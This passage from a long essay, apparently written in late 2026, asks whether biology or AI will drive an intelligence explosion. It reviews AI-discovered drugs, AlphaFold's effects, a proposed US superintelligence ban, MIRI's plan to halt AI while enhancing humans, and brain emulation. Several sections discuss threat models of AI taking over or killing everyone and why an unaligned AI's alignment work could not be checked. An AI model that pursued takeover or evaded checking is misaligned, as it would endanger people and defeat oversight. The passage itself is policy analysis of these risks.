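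The reader has the stronger argument, because a method that replaced part of a trial would be more valuable than any single drug. But regulators would first have to see the method predict the results of real trials, and the first of those trials would take as long as they do now. Von Neumann's example can also support the opposite view, since drug development became more expensive in the decades after computers arrived.

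An employee of an AI company told Teslo over dinner that AI will soon be so persuasive that political obstacles won't matter. She was unconvinced, and compared medicine to housing, which has become less affordable even though builders have known how to build good homes for decades. But her own evidence suggests that politics can change without AGI. She credits faster trials with part of the rise of Chinese biotechnology companies, whose share of large Western drug companies' licensing deals has grown from zero to more than half in ten years.

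Pearlman (2026), in *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?*, quotes a post from August in which Amodei expects that it will be possible to cure most disease in about 5 to 10 years. Drugs usually take 7 to 8 years from the start of trials to reach patients, so one that entered trials that month would arrive in 2033 or 2034. Meeting the early half of Amodei's range would therefore require either much faster trials or cures that companies are already testing.

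### The 2024 survey

Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group published the first broad survey of AI-discovered drugs in 2024. According to Santoro's summary, 80 to 90 percent of the roughly two dozen drugs that had finished Phase 1 succeeded, compared with a historical average of about half. In Phase 2, about 40 percent succeeded, which is roughly normal. If the Phase 3 success rate is also normal, an AI-discovered drug has a 9 to 18 percent chance of reaching the market, compared with the usual 5 to 10 percent.

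Santoro explains that a drug can fail because the molecule is bad or because the idea behind it is wrong. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule. Chemists know a lot about what makes a molecule stable and safe, so AI has plenty to learn from. Phase 2 tests whether blocking a certain protein helps people with a certain disease, which biologists often don't know.

This fits the data, but only ten drugs had finished Phase 2, and four of them had succeeded. If the true success rate were 60 percent, four or fewer successes out of ten would still happen about one time in six. Some companies may also have started with well-understood proteins, which would make their drugs safer for reasons unrelated to AI.

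Later reviews haven't been much more encouraging. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that a 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz, Scannell and the chemist Andreas Bender were among its co-authors. Investors have put more than $40 billion into the field this decade. Modelling by Shaywitz and his co-authors found that improving success in patients, especially around Phase 2, would help most, but much of the AI work is on finding molecules, where data are more plentiful.

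### AlphaFold and early drug research

AlphaFold offers a way to check whether solving one step speeds up the next. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) follows about 550,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and compares how research changed for those with and without a known structure when AlphaFold's predictions appeared in 2021. Scientists had already measured the structures of about 8 percent of the proteins, so the predictions added little for that group. For the rest, the predictions gave biologists a structure where they had had none.

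Basic research on the newly predicted proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. But Hill and Stein found no increase in experiments that test whether possible drugs stick to these proteins, an early step in drug development. Their estimate has wide margins of error, and companies often keep such experiments private. They think the most likely reason is that biologists still don't know what many of these proteins do in disease, and drug companies won't invest in a protein until that is known. Biologists may eventually learn this from the new basic research. By one estimate, approved drugs act on only about 15 percent of the 4,500 proteins that drugs could plausibly affect, so companies haven't run out of good targets.

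The evidence from patents is more favourable. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that patents were between 22.6 and 34.2 percent more likely to cite research that built on AlphaFold 2, a gain similar to that of other cutting-edge methods in the field. Both findings could be true, because AlphaFold may be helping inventors with proteins they already understood. It's also possible that the laboratories that adopted AlphaFold early would have produced patentable work anyway.

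### The drugs now in late trials

By mid-November 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Three of the leading candidates that AIAIAI.FYI tracks have reached Phase 3 or beyond.

| Drug and disease | What AI did | Stage | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Machine learning and physics simulations helped assess more than 13,000 compounds | FDA review | Decision in early 2027 |
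| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Generative AI proposed both the target protein and the molecule | Phase 3, about 320 patients | October 2029 |
| GB-0895, severe asthma | AI improved an antibody's grip on a known target and made it last longer | Two Phase 3 trials, 786 patients each | Late 2028 to early 2029 |

Zasocitinib will probably become the first approved drug that the press credits to AI. But its target was already known, and the head of research at Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, has said he wouldn't use the term "first AI-approved drug".

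Rentosertib is the better test because AI also chose its target, a protein that nobody had previously linked to lung scarring, according to one of the trial's lead investigators. In a Phase 2a trial of 71 patients, the volume of air patients could breathe out rose on average by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The disease normally reduces lung capacity, so an increase is impressive. But each of the trial's four groups had fewer than twenty patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that kills over several years.

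The first patient in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial received the drug in September 2026. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, reports that it can go from choosing a target to a candidate ready for safety tests in about 18 months, compared with the usual four to six years. The Phase 3 trial alone will take about three years. Each patient takes the drug for only one year, so most of the remaining time must go on recruiting patients at 47 hospitals and analysing the results. Those steps are slow because of how people organise trials, and a better system could shorten them without any new biology.

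Other candidates have failed. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, dropped its leading AI-discovered drug in 2025 when early signs of benefit didn't last. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS didn't get past an early trial. Such failures are normal in drug development, but they suggest that AI hasn't yet become much better at choosing which biological ideas to pursue.

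### The cancer vaccine

Intismeran autogene, a cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck, produced the most striking result of 2026, though it doesn't fit the usual idea of an AI-designed drug. The companies make it separately for each patient. A laboratory reads the DNA of the patient's tumour, and an algorithm selects up to 34 mutations that the immune system might learn to recognise. Moderna then makes mRNA that carries instructions for those targets, and the patient's cells use it to show the immune system what to attack.

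The Phase 3 trial enrolled 1,137 people whose surgeons had completely removed an advanced melanoma, a skin cancer that often returns. Two thirds received the vaccine with Keytruda, a standard immune drug, and the rest received Keytruda alone. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Merck, Moderna Phase 3 Melanoma Trial Meets Key Endpoints* reports that in a planned early analysis announced in August, vaccinated patients went significantly longer without the cancer returning or spreading to distant parts of the body.

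The announcement didn't give the size of the benefit. In an earlier, smaller trial, the vaccine cut the risk of recurrence or death by 49 percent over five years, according to OncLive (2026), although the data were compatible with anything from 11 to 71 percent. Neither result shows yet how much longer patients live. Researchers measured recurrence because it comes sooner than death, which is one reason they had an answer by 2026.

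AI's role in the vaccine was to choose the targets. People had spent decades working out how to deliver mRNA into cells, and Keytruda was already on the market. Choosing targets by hand for every patient would be too expensive, so the product needs the algorithm. But the trial can't show how good the algorithm's choices were, because every vaccinated patient received targets it had picked. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often cancer returned in patients given those targets and in patients given targets chosen another way.

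## When biology could still decide the outcome

The first genetically enhanced researchers couldn't start work before about 2050. Biology could therefore start a singularity only if AGI takes longer than most current forecasts suggest, perhaps because AI research stalls or governments stop it, or if biologists build AGI first. Neuroscientists might do that by copying a human brain into a computer.

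### If AI research stalls

The stall would have to last until at least 2050, ten years past Erdil's median date for full automation.

*Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, a 2026 FAQ by a supporter of genetic enhancement, argues that AI might take that long. ("Reprogenetics" means choosing or changing the genes of future children.) The argument has four steps:

1. AI learned most of its abilities from examples that people had produced.
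2. This explains AI's rapid improvement without implying that AI is good at working out things nobody has taught it. People still learn from far fewer examples and are better at coming up with useful new concepts.
3. Researchers may therefore lack some of the ideas they need for AGI.
4. AI's help with AI research doesn't change this much, because a shortage of code isn't what holds up the most important research.

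The second step is hard to reconcile with AI's proofs in 2026 of conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, because there was no human proof to copy. The fourth step is also weaker than it was, because in Anthropic's tests Claude was getting better at choosing what to do next in research as well as at coding.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. AI has made its most impressive progress where a computer can check the answer, so it might level off at work that is hard to check, such as deciding which research is worth doing. People would then have to keep making those decisions, which would limit how fast the loop could run. A shortage of chips would slow it further. *How to Make Superbabies* mentions a possible war between the United States and China in which nobody can protect their chip factories from being blown up. That could set AI back by years, though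 a delay until 2050 would probably happen only if nobody rebuilt the factories for a long time.

The FAQ also sets a high bar for AGI, defining it as a system likely to take over the world shortly after someone creates it. AI could fall short of that for decades and still do nearly all AI research. In that case, the FAQ would be right about AGI, but biology still wouldn't come first.

According to the FAQ, no one should be more than about 80 percent sure that AGI will arrive within 15 years. The FAQ concedes that genetic enhancement will be "almost totally useless" if AGI does arrive by then. To show the value of a longer wait, it supposes that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year. The same calculation, starting at the end of 2026, gives the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived on two dates, when children edited in 2030 begin research and when the first children from iterated embryo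 selection do.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a given year | Chance of no AGI by 2050 | Chance of no AGI by 2059 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62% | 51% |
| 5% | 29% | 18% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 0.06% |

The FAQ uses yearly chances of 5 and 10 percent as examples and calls 10 percent extremely aggressive. Patel's forecast that AI will match the best experts by 2030 implies a yearly chance above 10 percent, which would leave biology almost no chance of deciding the outcome.

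However, assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI understates the odds of a long delay. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that current methods are good enough, in which case AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, and a 20 percent chance that they aren't, in which case the yearly chance is only 2 percent. The chance of no AGI by 2050 is then about 13 percent, almost entirely from the case where current methods aren't good enough. Someone could therefore expect AGI within a few years and still think there was a one in eight chance that enhanced people would come before AGI.

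There is good reason to think a first generation of genetically enhanced people is possible by the 2030s, provided they stay close to the natural human range. The FAQ points out that billions of living people already provide evidence about which genes matter, so geneticists don't have to wait for enhanced children to grow up to find out. Most of the remaining work is on stem cells, where experiments are fairly quick and researchers can try many of them in animals. AI that had stalled below AGI would still be useful in this work, so progress in genetics could continue.

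Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up, and the FAQ's author would probably switch to this approach if someone funded it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without that much money, the author expects it to take decades, partly because each attempt would take months or years and the skull and blood-brain barrier make treatments hard to deliver. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but they can't reliably show whether it would make a person more intelligent.

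### The bill to ban superintelligence

A government could also cause the delay on purpose. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban superintelligent AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence more broadly than most people do. The ban would cover AGI because the definition includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

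The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced closure. The United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to stop other countries from building it.

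The bill lists six "precursor" traits and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves describe current models as able to automate research, so the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. This is a serious practical problem. But a rule meant to prevent an intelligence explosion would have to apply before AI could do the research alone, and any such rule would probably ban some useful systems.

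In November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he said would be an important priority for the next Congress and might even attract some Republicans. Such a bill would need to define the term clearly. Reason notes that the September bill uses it once and doesn't define it.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the September bill, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and describes AI as a race with China. Some people who worry about AI think the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for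 years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Casar acknowledges that others object to any mandatory American pause without an international agreement. This objection matters most to the question of what starts a singularity, because if only one country stopped, the loop could still run in another.

The bill by itself wouldn't give biology a larger role. Sanders and Casar's summary includes no programme for enhancing people, and Casar has said he is excited about medical breakthroughs from the kinds of AI that the pause wouldn't affect. But other people want a halt partly to give biology time to catch up.

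### Stopping AI to enhance people first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Nobody knows how to solve the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI goals that people would want it to have. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares human researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell a theory that would make gold from one that wouldn't. An alchemist who was wrong could try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would not survive a comparable mistake about superintelligence.

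Many AI researchers hope to have AI do the alignment research for them. The supplement replies that an AI able to solve the problem would be dangerously intelligent, and that people wouldn't be able to check its answer. It suggests making people smarter instead. Einstein worked out general relativity mostly by thinking, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. People one or two steps beyond him might be able to notice their own biases and know when an idea would really work. They would also have ordinary human brains and emotions, so others could judge their motives more easily than a machine's.

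Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the halt must come first. Enhanced researchers might need decades to solve alignment, so they couldn't win a race against AI companies. The supplement says enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", calls its chance of success very uncertain, and recommends trying other approaches during the halt. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* and the discussion below it describe a similar plan, in which countries cooperate to prevent powerful AGI until people have developed enhancement, brain emulation or some other way forward.

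Smarter people might help even if they never solved alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that they could design better treaties and institutions. They might also speed up science and medicine enough to weaken the case for taking risks with AI. The FAQ's author agrees that a credible alternative could reduce the motive to build AGI, but expects a fairly small effect because many people developing AI want money, power or status.

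GeneSmith, the gene-editing entrepreneur, supports genetic enhancement for the same reason and gives rough odds. *How to Make Superbabies* gives a more than 50 percent chance that AI takes over the world before the first enhanced generation grows up. It gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that gene editing becomes "the most important technology in the world" because AGI takes a long time or because a war or an AI disaster delays superintelligence. The two figures needn't add up to 100 percent because AI might, for example, arrive early without taking over and leave gene editing with little strategic importance.

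These are the guesses of one person, GeneSmith, who was raising money for a gene-editing company when the essay appeared in early 2025. They also predate the automation figures and mathematical proofs of 2026, which make a long natural delay less likely. But members of Congress are now proposing a ban, which makes a deliberate delay somewhat more likely. The upper end of GeneSmith's range looks high today, but around 10 percent is hard to rule out.

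The main difficulty with the plan is how long the halt would have to last. A halt that began tomorrow would have to last about 24 years before the first enhanced researchers could start work, and then for however long they needed. Meanwhile, computers would keep getting cheaper. If the computing available per dollar doubled every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1.3 million in 2050, even if nobody improved the software. Inspectors can watch the few companies that can spend a billion dollars, but it would be harder to watch the far larger number of organisations that can spend a million. Governments could slow this trend by restricting chip production, at a considerable cost to the rest of the economy.

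The FAQ compares a pause to bailing out a leaking boat, which is pointless unless someone is also repairing the hull. By its reasoning, having enhanced people ready a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. This is a good argument for starting the genetic work early if a long pause is possible, but it doesn't show that governments could sustain one for a generation.

Another objection is that a person with an IQ of 200 couldn't control a machine far more intelligent than that. Supporters reply that a machine with the right goals wouldn't need to be controlled, so enhanced people would only have to design one. The reply is reasonable, but it means the plan still ends with people building superintelligence. Biological enhancement would determine who built it and how safely, but machines would still drive the intelligence explosion that followed.

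### Copying a brain into a computer

Brain emulation would give biology a more direct role. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, describes emulation as scanning a particular person's brain, turning the scan into a model and running the model on a computer.

To scan a brain in enough detail, neuroscientists usually preserve it, cut it into slices about a two-thousandth of the width of a human hair, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them, called synapses. To simulate the brain, programmers give each neuron an equation for when it fires, based on the signals it receives. The computer then updates all the neurons repeatedly, in tiny time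 steps.

Neuroscientists have mapped the complete brains of a few small animals.

| What they mapped | Neurons | Synapses | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| A roundworm's nervous system | 302 | About 7,000 | 1986 |
| A fruit fly larva's brain | About 3,000 | About 550,000 | 2023 |
| An adult fruit fly's brain | About 139,000 | More than 50 million | 2024 |
| A cubic millimetre of mouse brain | About 84,000 | About 520 million | 2025 |
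| For comparison: a whole human brain | About 86 billion | Roughly 100 trillion | – |

Later in 2025, another team released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons.

Philip Shiu and colleagues used the 2024 map to simulate the brain of an adult fly. They gave every neuron the same simple equation, switched on the neurons that detect sugar, and watched which others became active. The model correctly identified neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check against experiments were right. This is impressive for such a simple model, but it is far from a complete emulation, because it didn't learn and left out hormones and many other chemical signals.

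A map of a brain's connections may not be enough to reproduce what the brain does. The roundworm has only 302 neurons, yet almost forty years after the map of their connections appeared, researchers still couldn't reproduce everything the worm does. Such a map doesn't show exactly how strongly each connection acts or how chemicals in the brain change its effect from moment to moment.

A human brain is also far larger than anything in the table, with a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Imaging the mouse map's single cubic millimetre took just under six months and produced about 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of images. At that rate, the same microscopes would take around 600,000 years to image a human brain, so finishing in ten years would require about 60,000 sets of them. The images would fill more than 2 million petabytes. Faster microscopes would reduce the time or the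 number of sets needed, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to bring the project down to an ordinary scale.

Correcting the map would also be a huge job. Correcting the adult fly's map took roughly 33 person-years, and at the same effort per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million. Better AI could make most of the corrections instead, but the more emulation depends on better AI, the less likely it is to arrive before AGI.

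Computing power may be less of an obstacle. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a human emulation would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second if simple equations for each neuron were enough. The fastest supercomputers reached that speed in 2022. The estimate rose to 10²² if the model had to include the detailed electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron, and to 10²⁵ if it also had to include the chemistry inside cells. Eth argues that much of the brain's processing happens at these smaller scales, and that scans of dead tissue can't capture it. He thinks emulation probably requires enormous numbers of tiny probes recording from inside a living brain.

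If neuroscientists did succeed first, biology would have started the singularity, because studying the brain would have led to machine intelligence without anyone having to invent a general method of thinking. But machines would keep it going. An emulation of a skilled researcher would also be an AGI, since it could do that person's intellectual work on a computer, and its owners could copy it without waiting for a child to grow up. Eth cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people. At that speed, an emulation would do twenty years of thinking in about a week.

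The acceleration might begin slowly. Even under the most favourable of the 2008 estimates, one of today's fastest supercomputers could run roughly one emulated researcher at normal human speed. One extra researcher wouldn't change much, and running the emulation 1,000 times faster would take 1,000 times the computing. Eth expects emulations to improve themselves more slowly than AI designed from scratch, because the brain's structure is messy and hard to modify. He thinks emulations would eventually help build the more powerful kind of AI, and his main argument for emulation is that this would be safer than having ordinary people build it.

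Neuroscientists might also learn enough to help build AGI before they could emulate anyone. If they found out how brains learn from so few examples, engineers could use the same method in an ordinary AI system without copying a particular brain. Eth calls this neuromorphic AGI and worries that work on emulation would lead to it by accident. If AI research stalled for lack of ideas, this would probably be the most likely way for biology to restart it, because it doesn't require a complete human brain scan or a generation of enhanced children.

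Even supporters of human enhancement are wary of emulation. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls it more difficult, more speculative and riskier than improving brains that already work. The FAQ's author expects it to take longer than genetic enhancement. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei writes that uploading a mind is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles would probably delay it beyond the first 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. On his forecast, the first human emulation would therefore come years after AGI.
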